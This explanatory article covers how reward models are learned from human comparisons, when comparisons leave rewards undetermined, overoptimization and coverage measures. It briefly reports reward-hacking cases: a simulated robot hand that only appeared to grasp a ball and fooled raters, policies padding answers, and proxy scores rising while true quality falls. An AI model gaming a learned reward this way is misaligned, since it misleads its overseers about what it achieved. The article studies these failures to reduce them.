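# Query coverage and how learned reward models extrapolate beyond compared behaviors

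## Learning a reward from comparisons, and using it on new behavior

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to an AI system's behavior. Developers fit it to human judgments of the form "this behavior is better than that one" and then use it to score behavior that nobody has compared. This lets them train a system on tasks for which no one can write a formula for success, such as summarizing a post faithfully or making a simulated robot do a backflip. But they need to know which of the scores on new behavior they can trust.

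*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The 2011 proposals replaced a hand-written reward with human preferences between behaviors. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) appeared about a decade later, with language models. Language model developers now also take rewards from programs that verify an answer and from other language models that grade it. They still use learned preference models for open-ended tasks where no program can check the response, which is the setting of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026).

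### From comparisons to a score

For a language model, a behavior is a response y to a prompt x. In a control task, it is a trajectory, which is a sequence of states (or observations) and actions. In a comparison, or query, a rater sees two behaviors and judges which is better.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could also declare a tie or mark the clips as incomparable, and the researchers dropped the incomparable pairs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked raters to choose between two summaries of the same Reddit post, and released 64,832 such comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with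 human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them into the dataset as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so the number of pairs can overstate how much information the raters provided.

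To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring y to y′ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of preferring either behavior, while a gap of 2 gives an 88% chance of preferring the one with the higher reward, and a gap of 4 gives a 98% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. To compare two trajectories, they add up the rewards of the steps in each and put the two sums into the formula.

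Fitting the model means choosing r so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each comparison with winner y and loser y′, the loss is

−log σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. If the model puts y ahead by 2 and the rater agrees, the loss is 0.13; if the rater disagrees, it is 2.13. Where raters choose y 88 times in 100, the gap that minimizes the average is about 2. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

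The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. A score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0.

Raters also disagree with one another. In the InstructGPT project, labelers agreed about 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for some of this disagreement by treating close calls as small differences in reward, but it also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference grows. People make mistakes even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%.

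The fitted function's form lets it score new behavior. Developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. The model scores every response with the same parameters, so learning from a judgment about one pair also shifts the scores of many other responses, including ones that no rater will ever read. This sharing makes the method useful, but it also causes the problems with extrapolation.

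### Optimizing a policy against the score

A policy is the system that produces the behavior, formally a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to each prompt x. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs in three steps. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations by labelers, then fitted a reward model to comparisons, and finally used reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score, starting from the imitation-trained policy, which is called the reference policy, π_ref. In control tasks the steps often run at the same time. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the policy acted while raters compared clips and the reward model updated. The raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, so the learned score was the only guide for the rest.

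Developers rarely maximize the score alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over the responses that π produces, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, and the optimized policy always gives that kind but is otherwise unchanged. The divergence is then log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one type of output and to keep its outputs near those in the reward model's training data.

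How well the penalty does the latter depends on β. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the policy that maximizes the penalized objective, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales. On the Bradley–Terry scale, an error of half a point is small, the difference between a 50% and a 62% preference. But if β = 0.1, scoring a response half a point too high multiplies its odds under the optimized policy by e^5, almost 150.

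Best-of-N sampling needs no further training. It draws N responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the method's divergence from the original policy as log N − (N − 1)/N. That is 1.8 nats for N = 16, about 6 for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000, the largest number they tried.

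Either way, the procedure searches for behavior with unusually high scores, which is rare in the data. InstructGPT labelers ranked at most nine responses together, and the best of nine lies on average at the 90th percentile of what the policy produces, while the best of a thousand lies at the 99.9th. Moreover, most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the imitation-trained policies, and only some came from policies already optimized against a reward model. Developers thus train the reward model on the output of earlier policies and then apply it to the output of the current one, a mismatch that Tang, Chen and He (2026) call "reward shift" in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. A reward model that predicts well on the earlier output may not predict well on the current output. Liu and colleagues add that the optimized policy may favor responses that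 were "rare or entirely absent" in the original comparisons.

To study the damage, Gao and colleagues distinguish the proxy reward, which is the learned score, from the gold reward, which is the standard it is meant to track. Human labels were too expensive for the measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs with this model and fitted smaller proxy models to those labels. They could then optimize a policy against a proxy and measure the gold score at every stage. These measurements show overoptimization, the range in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls.

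Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π. The regret of a learned policy is J of the best available policy minus J of the learned one, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines it. If the best policy averages 3.0 and the learned one 2.4, the regret is 0.6. Some work, such as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), includes the KL penalty in J. Outside synthetic experiments, nobody can compute regret because nobody observes the true reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore considers a set of plausible rewards around the learned one and compares the chosen policy with the best policy under each of those rewards.

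A reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of the regret of a policy optimized against it. The model may misjudge thousands of mediocre responses without increasing regret, provided none of them gets a top score. But one bad response with an inflated score can be enough to ruin the policy if the optimizer finds it.

### Three causes of error on a new behavior

A reward model can score a new behavior wrongly because of which behaviors the raters compared, how many comparisons they made, or errors in their judgments. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to know which one produced the error.

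Comparisons can leave the reward for some behaviors undetermined. Stiennon and colleagues limited their task to summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, a token being a word or part of one. If raters always favored the longer summary within this limit, because it holds more of the post, their judgments would fit a reward function that rises with length forever. They would also fit one that rises up to 48 tokens and falls afterwards. The two functions agree on every pair within the limit, so collecting more comparisons of short summaries would not separate them, but they disagree about whether a 300-token summary is better than a 48-token one. A learned reward that favors excessive length is plausible, since Gao and colleagues mention that optimized policies in other InstructGPT experiments wrote very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

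When a reward model has too little data, collecting more of the same data reduces the error. Suppose raters prefer y to y′ 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. After 100 independent judgments of that pair, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.20, half the size of the gap itself. After 10,000 judgments, the standard error is about 0.02. In practice, training sets spread their labels over many pairs, and reward models improve slowly. Gao and colleagues found that their models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons. In the summarization work, each doubling of the training data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points.

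The raters may also have judged wrongly. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball, and the raters approved. A reward model that reproduces this approval fits its labels perfectly, but the labels are wrong. Random errors are less serious because they average out as labels accumulate, so they amount to a shortage of data. More labels do not correct mistakes that raters share. The synthetic design of Gao and colleagues rules out rater error because the gold model both supplies the labels and defines the truth. They name this as the main limitation of their results.

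Liu and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions when they list identifiability, estimation error and misspecification among the problems of learning from human feedback. Misspecification is broader than rater error because it also covers raters whose choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The sections below cover undetermined scores and scarce data. The standard there is the raters' considered judgment, and the question is how far it can be recovered from a finite set of comparisons.

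### Where the problem comes from

Soares (2015) described the undetermined case in *The Value Learning Problem*, before anyone had fitted a reward model to a large language model's output. He imagined a system that learns what to value from labeled outcomes, with happy people rated high and suffering people rated low. The data include no lifelike puppets that imitate happiness, so the system cannot learn from the labels whether to value them. Soares asked how a system could identify the dimensions on which its data are uninformative and query its operators about them. He also noted that such a system might spend its first weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation, and reach the question of whether brains matter only after the programmers had lost interest.

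Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) listed the problem first among eight research topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, calling it "inductive ambiguity identification". They asked how to train a system to detect cases that its training data leave highly underdetermined and notify its overseers of them. They included situations in which the data do not suffice to specify the correct reward function. They illustrated the problem with a parable about a classifier meant to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In its training photographs, every Soviet tank stood in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, so the classifier learned to measure brightness. The system they wanted would detect that it had no picture of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and query its overseers.

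One existing method, "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, came close. The learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the labels. It answers when these hypotheses agree on a new case, and otherwise returns a special symbol and requests a label. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Taylor's group worked, illustrates the idea with a classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs and must now classify a wild cat. According to the talk, the guarantees hold only for very simple classes of hypotheses, and only if the true hypothesis is among them. Neither condition is safe to assume for a neural network with billions of parameters. A standard reward model also lacks the special symbol, so it returns a number for any text without indicating whether that number is a guess.

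To decide how far to trust a reward model's scores, a reader can first work out what the comparisons determine about the reward, how well they cover the behavior the model will score, and what determines the scores where comparisons are missing. The next steps are to test the model on behavior no rater has judged, estimate its uncertainty, and choose further comparisons. The last steps are to decide how hard to optimize against the reward and to collect new comparisons as the policy changes.

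## Work out what the comparisons can determine

Before training, a developer can find out which scores the comparisons will leave undetermined. To do this, they imagine having unlimited data and check which reward functions would still fit it. The result depends on which behaviors the raters compared and how they made their choices.

### Items with separate scores

Take a fixed list of responses, each with its own score. Draw a point for each response and a line between any two that raters compared. This picture is the comparison graph. With unlimited labels, every line gives an exact difference in score, because one can solve the Bradley–Terry formula for it:

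r(y) − r(y′) = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of judgments that favor y. The differences add up along a path. If raters prefer poem A to poem B 73% of the time and poem B to poem C 88% of the time, the gaps are 1 and 2. Poem A therefore leads poem C by 3 and would win about 95% of their comparisons, although nobody compared them.

Without a path, there is nothing to add up. Suppose raters compared poems with poems and code with code. Adding 100 to the score of every piece of code changes no difference within either group, so the fit is exactly as good as before, but now all the code outranks all the poems. Subtracting 100 reverses the ranking and fits equally well. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use this case to point out that within-domain comparisons give no grounds for comparing scores across domains. Each connected part of the graph has its own arbitrary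 constant. A graph in one piece leaves only the zero point of the scale open, which is harmless, while a graph in five pieces leaves four unknown offsets between them. (A graph can also hang together by a few lines only, in which case the offsets exist but noisy labels estimate them poorly.)

An unknown offset matters only in some uses. If all responses to a prompt share the same offset, it does not change which one best-of-N selects, and it cancels out of the KL-penalized policy when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. But the offset does matter when a developer filters a mixed dataset by keeping everything that scores above 3. It also matters when a request could be met with either a poem or a program, because the two kinds of response may have different offsets.

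When each pair has only a few labels, even a connected graph can leave scores undetermined. A response that won all its comparisons has no best-fitting score, because the loss keeps falling as its lead grows, to 0.018 at a lead of 4 and 0.00005 at 10. The fit has a finite solution only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other, a condition called strong connectivity. Preference datasets for language models often have a single label per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues note that fitting such labels without regularization could push the gaps between scores toward infinity, and that the smoothness of neural networks helps keep them finite. The size of a gap then depends on the network as well as on the raters' labels.

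Real datasets are also far from connected. MultiPref, which Kaufmann and colleagues use in their experiments, covers 5,323 prompts. If raters compare only responses to the same prompt, its comparison graph has at least 5,323 separate parts. A reward model can rank responses in different parts only because it computes all its scores from shared features.

### Scores built from shared features

The simplest such model is linear. Describe each response by three numbers, for correctness, length and flattery, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them:

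r = w₁ · correctness + w₂ · length + w₃ · flattery.

Only the difference in features between two responses affects the rater's choice. In fifty comparisons, only the first response is correct and the two are otherwise alike, so the difference is (1, 0, 0). In fifty others, only the first response is correct and it is also one unit longer, so the difference is (1, 1, 0). Suppose raters favor the first response 88% of the time in the first group and 95% in the second, and these rates would hold however many pairs they judged. Then w₁ = 2 and w₁ + w₂ = 3, so w₂ = 1. The comparisons therefore determine the effect of length, even though no pair differed in length alone.

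The flattery weight appears in neither equation. Training still gives it a value, but the raters' comparisons don't determine that value. The table shows three sets of weights that fit the data equally well. It also shows what each set predicts for a pair the raters never saw, a correct plain answer against a wrong flattering one, with a difference of (1, 0, −1).

| Weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) | Correct over wrong | Correct and longer over wrong | Correct and plain over wrong and flattering |
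|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 88% | 95% | 88% |
| (2, 1, 2) | 88% | 95% | 50% |
| (2, 1, 4) | 88% | 95% | 12% |

Now suppose all hundred pairs differed by (1, 1, 0). The data then fix only the sum, w₁ + w₂ = 3. The weights (3, 0, 0) describe raters who care only about correctness, and (0, 3, 0) describes raters who care only about length. Both predict the same 95%. But when a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one, the first set scores the short answer 3 points higher and the second scores it 3 points lower.

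In a linear model, the data determine the score difference of a new pair exactly when its feature difference is a sum of multiples of the differences already compared. In the original example, the difference (0, 1, 0) meets this condition because it equals (1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0), but (1, 0, −1) does not. Checking the condition requires only the feature vectors, so it can be done before any rater has answered.

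The comparison graph is the special case in which each response has its own feature. Shared features can connect poems to code, but only if a feature has the same weight in both. If a fourth feature is 1 for code and 0 for poems, it cancels in every within-domain pair, so the comparisons don't determine its weight, and the offset between poems and code is unknown again. In a neural network, which learns its own features, shared parameters are an even weaker guarantee of such a connection. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers experts who each label a private set of pairs. Fitting one expert's labels also changes the scores of trajectories that only the others labeled, but the paper describes this as an optimization mechanism and "not an identifiability result".

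### When an ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general way to decide whether undetermined scores matter. They treat a source of data as a function f that maps a reward function to the data it would produce in unlimited quantity. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). The division of all reward functions into these groups is called the invariance partition of f. In the flattery example, the three rows of the table belong to one group, so no label of the kinds collected can separate them.

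The intended use has a partition too. Let g take a reward function and return whatever the developer wants from it, such as the best policy. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In the flattery example, ranking plain answers by correctness and length satisfies this condition, but ranking them against flattering answers does not. Later work addresses these questions in the same order. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), for instance, first characterizes the rewards that produce the same comparisons and then studies which guarantees hold despite the ambiguity.

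Skalse and colleagues apply the framework to sequential tasks with finitely many states and actions. The reward R(s, a, s′) may depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. The return G of a trajectory or trajectory fragment is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Two kinds of change to R recur in their results.

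Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in a doorway and 0 everywhere else. A robot gains 9 for entering the doorway and loses 10 for leaving it one step later. Discounted to the moment of entry, the loss is also worth 9, so the robot gains nothing by walking in and out. In any infinite trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The returns of all trajectories from the same starting state shift by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for any environment dynamics.

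Masking leaves the reward of impossible and unreachable transitions completely unconstrained. A transition is impossible if the environment never produces it, and unreachable if no trajectory from a permitted starting state contains it. A rater who sees only real behavior never judges either kind.

### Why noisy raters reveal more than perfect ones

Skalse and colleagues then work out what unlimited comparisons determine. They model a noisy rater with the Boltzmann distribution, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry model with a constant κ for the rater's consistency:

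P(fragment 1 preferred to fragment 2) = σ(κ · (G₁ − G₂)).

If such a rater compares all possible fragments of all lengths, the data determine the reward of every transition except impossible ones (Theorem 3.8). The proof uses a comparison between a single transition and an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If the rater prefers the transition with probability p, its reward is R = (1/κ) · log(p / (1 − p)). If κ is unknown, the data determine the reward only up to scale.

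Comparisons determine less about the reward if the rater sees only complete trajectories from starting states. They don't determine the rewards on unreachable transitions, or any potential shaping that gives all starting states the same Φ (Theorem 3.9). This shaping changes the return of every such trajectory by the same amount, so comparing them can't detect it. Comparing short fragments does detect it, because the change in a fragment's return also depends on Φ at the state where the fragment ends. Neither ambiguity matters for finding the best policy in the same environment.

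A rater who never errs reveals less, because they pick the fragment with the higher return whether it is ahead by 0.1 or by 10. The data therefore show the order of the returns but not the distances between them. Theorem 3.10 gives bounds on what this order determines. In every environment, multiplying the reward by a positive constant leaves all choices unchanged. In some environments, so does any transformation that preserves the order of the transitions' rewards and keeps a reward of 0 at 0. How much the reward can change without affecting the choices depends on the ties and near-ties that the environment produces. For example, suppose one action earns 1, another earns 1 + γ, and the agent can repeat either. Taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second once, which fixes the ratio of their rewards.

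Rankings don't show how much better one outcome is than another, which matters when actions have uncertain outcomes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing gives a reward of −10. If winning gives 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and is the better action. If winning gives 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the safe action is better. A perfect rater ranks the outcomes as win, safe, lose in both cases, so no number of labels is enough to determine whether to gamble.

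In principle, a Boltzmann rater solves the problem because it makes fewer mistakes when the gap in reward is larger. With κ = 1, it wrongly prefers the safe outcome to a win of 9 about once in 8,100 judgments, and to a win of 11 about once in 60,000. Detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of judgments on one pair, and Skalse and colleagues stress that their results assume unlimited data. The results also depend on the exact form of the noise. If the rater sometimes answered at random, at the rate Christiano and colleagues assumed, it would prefer both wins to the safe outcome about equally often, and a model that ignored the random answers would estimate both gaps at about 2.9.

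If the noise varies from pair to pair in unknown ways, the comparisons again fail to determine the distances between rewards. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a rater whose attention scales the reward difference in each pair. An 88% preference can then come from a gap of 2 under full attention or a gap of 20 under a tenth of it. If attention can take any value for each pair, every reward that orders the compared pairs as the majority did can reproduce the observed probabilities. If raters can also have a default leaning in each pair, any reward can. The paper concludes that a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind cannot resolve this on their own. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* shows that even the direction of preference is undetermined if raters may be adversarial, because the comparisons fit a reward with trustworthy raters exactly as well as the reversed reward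 with raters who always invert their answers.

### When the environment changes

A reward learned in a simulator may have to guide a real robot, whose actions have somewhat different consequences. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows how badly this transfer can fail when the data depend only on each action's average reward over the states it might lead to. Demonstrations by an optimal expert are data of this kind, because the best action depends on these averages.

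If a robot's grasp succeeds half the time in the simulator, and the true reward is 1 for success and 0 for a drop, the average reward is 0.5. A reward of −52 for success and 53 for a drop has the same average, so the demonstrations fit both. If the real gripper succeeds 60% of the time, the true average rises to 0.6, while the alternative gives 0.6 × (−52) + 0.4 × 53 = −10. Other pairs of rewards that average 0.5 in the simulator could produce any real-world average.

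The theorem generalizes this to every state and action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments. For any chosen average in the new environment, some reward fits the training data and gives that average. The proof uses two linear equations per state and action, one for each environment's average. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution. In this example, observing the average in a second environment would determine the rewards, since only 1 and 0 give 0.5 at even odds and 0.6 at the better odds. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest collecting data from several environments.

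The theorem requires a reward that depends on the successor state s′. A reward that depends only on the state and the action gives each action a single number, so it cannot trade off one outcome of that action against another. The theorem does not apply to reward models of this form, but using one means assuming that raters do not care how an action turns out.

The theorem only partly applies to comparisons of trajectories. A rater watching the clips sees whether the robot dropped the object, so Boltzmann comparisons of fragments determine the rewards for dropping and not dropping it separately. But they don't constrain the reward for transitions that never occurred in training. If the simulator's floor was always dry, for example, they don't constrain the reward for slipping, which becomes possible on a wet floor. Skalse and colleagues expect the learned reward to depend mostly on the learning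 algorithm's inductive bias when the reachable states differ greatly from those in training.

### What the raters had in mind

The analysis so far assumes that raters judge a fragment by the reward collected within it. Knox and colleagues call this the partial-return model and show that it can leave the best policy undetermined under ordinary conditions. They assume that the two fragments in a comparison have equal length, as they usually do in practice. This rules out the comparison with an empty fragment that Theorem 3.8 depends on.

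If two clips have the same length and rewards aren't discounted, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both clips' total rewards by the same amount, so the preferences stay the same, but the best policy may change. For example, suppose each step in a maze gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the exit. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, and the best policy is then to avoid the exit forever. The shift doesn't change the best policy if every episode has the same length, which may be one reason researchers often force their tasks to a fixed length.

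When each clip is a single step, the preferences also contain no information about the discount factor, so they can't determine how to weigh a reward now against a larger one later. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications to language models use single-step clips.

People may not judge by partial return in any case. Imagine a clip of a car speeding toward a brick wall that ends just before the crash, and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape costs something and the imminent crash has cost nothing yet, so partial return favors the first clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have certain outcomes, this shortfall is

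V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V(s) is the total reward that the best policy would collect from state s onward. They call it the regret of the segment, which differs from the regret of a policy because it scores one clip.

If raters judge in this way, unlimited comparisons of all pairs determine the set of best policies, even without noise. Clips containing only optimal actions have a shortfall of 0 and all other clips have more, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal. This assumes that raters recognize optimal behavior. The result also does not protect against new dynamics, since Theorem 4.2 applies to the shortfall, which depends only on each action's average consequences when outcomes are uncertain.

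To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught 50 subjects the rules and payoffs of a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid and collected 1,812 preferences between short clips. On held-out preferences, the average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for the shortfall model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means that partial return typically gave the subject's actual choice a probability of 54% and the shortfall model 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The shortfall model fit better, but neither model described people closely. Training with the shortfall model led to near-optimal policies more often than training with partial return when the training sets held between 18 and about 90 preferences. With roughly 180 or more, both models always did.

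*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows what can go wrong when raters take the future into account and the learner does not allow for it. The raters judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value V of its last state, but the learner assumes they judge it by the rewards alone (partial return). Suppose raters compare pairs of single steps from the same state, and these comparisons connect all states in a graph. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals V plus a constant (Theorem 2). Because both steps start in the same state, that state's reward cancels, and the choice depends only on the values of the two states reached. The learner fits this difference in value as a difference in reward, and because the comparisons connect all states, the error affects every state.

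They illustrate the consequences with a cycle of three states. The agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε and takes it to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. The next move takes it to the goal, where the reward is M, and then it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the common or intermediate state indefinitely. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the best policy always moves on and earns an average of about 1.1 per step. The values of the three states, relative to the common state, are 0, 16.8 and 18.9. If a learner treats these values as rewards, staying in the intermediate state appears to yield 16.8 per step, while completing the cycle appears to yield about 2.1. The learner therefore stays and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average any policy can get.

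Marklund and colleagues also prove that a small amount of value mixed into the learned reward is enough to produce this outcome if M is large and ε is small. They see the same pattern in a 2018 experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. They concede that their definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real tasks. But results from the delivery game support the premise that people look ahead. The values of a clip's first and last states influenced preferences there, even among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return.

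### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Often a developer can neither collect more comparisons nor show that the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that in that case the usual methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits and optimize it as if it were the true one. They also object that the framework of Skalse and colleagues is binary, so a single reward that leads to a slightly different result makes a use count as prone to failure, even if the loss would be trivial.

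Their alternative starts from the feasible set, which contains all reward functions that fit the data. For each decision x and each reward r in the set, let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. They recommend the decision whose largest possible loss is smallest:

choose x to minimize the maximum of L(r, x) over all feasible r.

The remaining worst-case loss measures how uninformative the data are for this use. The ambiguity does not matter much if that loss is small, but if it is large, the developer must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

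In the flattery example, suppose the developer assumes that the free weight w₃ lies between −1 and 3. The correct plain answer then beats the wrong flattering one by 2 − w₃, which is also between −1 and 3. Choosing the correct answer loses at most 1 point, and choosing the flattering one could lose 3, so the rule selects the correct answer. Without limits on w₃, either choice could lose any amount, so the rule would give no guidance. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this problem by restricting all rewards to values between 0 and 1.

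They test the approach on a simulated road where an agent passes balls, squares and triangles, each with an unknown value to a person named Alice. They estimate how much Alice prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. One demonstration and five comparisons leave a range of possible answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which is off by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary feasible reward could be off by 1.64. The true figure was 0.39. Because the range includes 0, the feedback does not settle which policy Alice prefers, and a single fitted reward would not have shown this.

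The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the feasible set, which may not be the case if the learner has the wrong model of the raters. In the three-state cycle, a learner that assumes partial return gets a feasible set with only one reward, up to an additive constant. It calculates a worst-case loss of 0 for its choice of policy and recommends staying in the intermediate state forever.

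## Measure how well the comparisons cover what will be scored

Comparisons can be enough to identify a reward in principle and still give a poor estimate of it. In the flattery example, a single pair that differs in flattery makes the third weight identifiable, but its estimate then depends on one rater's choice. A developer therefore needs to know how well the comparisons cover the behavior that the model will score, not just whether they cover it.

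Coverage is always relative to a target, which can be one policy, every policy in some class, or a fixed distribution of prompts and responses. The same comparisons can cover one target well and another badly.

### How often the data contain each behavior

The simplest measure is the density ratio, which divides a behavior's probability under a policy by its probability in the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the coverage of a policy as the smallest constant C for which

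(probability under the policy) / (probability in the data) ≤ C

for every state and action. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the response. A policy that always gives a kind of answer found in 1% of the data has C = 100, and lower values are better.

The constant C limits how much the reward model's error can grow. If the scores are off by 0.02 on average over the data and C = 100, they are off by at most 2 on average over the policy's responses. The error reaches 2 if all of it lies in the 1% of the data that the policy now produces.

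Tang and colleagues replace the largest ratio with its root mean square over the training data. In this example the ratio is 100 on 1% of the data and 0 elsewhere, so their coefficient is √(0.01 × 100²) = 10. They prove that the average error under the policy is at most this coefficient times the root-mean-square error on the training distribution. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the training error is 0.05, the average error under the policy can reach 0.5.

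They also bound the coefficient by the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. If programming questions make up 5% of the labeled prompts but 50% of the prompts in use, the prompt factor is about 2.3. With a response factor of 10, the error could grow up to 23-fold. Labeling more programming prompts lowers the prompt factor, and labeling responses closer to the current policy's output lowers the response factor.

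For language models, no dataset can give a small C for every possible policy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. In any dataset's distribution, at least one of them has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, so the policy that always gives that response has a C of at least 10⁴⁷⁰.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, therefore consider only policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy, a condition they prove sufficient for reinforcement learning on fresh samples. But they point out that the density ratio can be enormous even when the divergence is small. Suppose a policy gives one response 1% of the time, and the reference policy gives it with probability 10⁻⁴⁶. The density ratio for that response is 10⁴⁴. If the two policies are otherwise alike, their divergence is still only about 1 nat, because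 the divergence is an average in which that response has a weight of just 1%.

A developer can compute the ratio only in part. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that coverage of the best policy depends on that policy, which is unknown. For an existing language model, the ratio is easy to compute on a sample of responses, because both the model and the reference policy assign a probability to any response. But the largest ratios may belong to responses outside the sample.

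The density ratio is also a poor fit for comparison data. It doesn't account for similarity between behaviors, so a response that differs from a labeled one by a comma can count as uncovered. It also doesn't depend on which behaviors raters compared with each other. If half of the data are poems and half are programs, and the policy produces the same mixture, then C is 1, the best possible value. But if raters only compared poems with poems and programs with programs, the reward offset between poems and programs is still unknown.

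Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address the second problem by measuring coverage through differences in reward. Write Δr for r(y) − r(y′) and Δr* for the same difference under the true reward r*. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives their coefficient for language models as the largest value, over all rewards r that the model could represent, of

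(average of Δr* − Δr over the target) / √(average of (Δr* − Δr)² over the compared pairs),

or 0 if that value is negative. In the numerator, y comes from the policy of interest and y′ from a baseline policy. The numerator is a candidate reward's error about how far the policy beats the baseline, and the denominator is its error on the comparisons.

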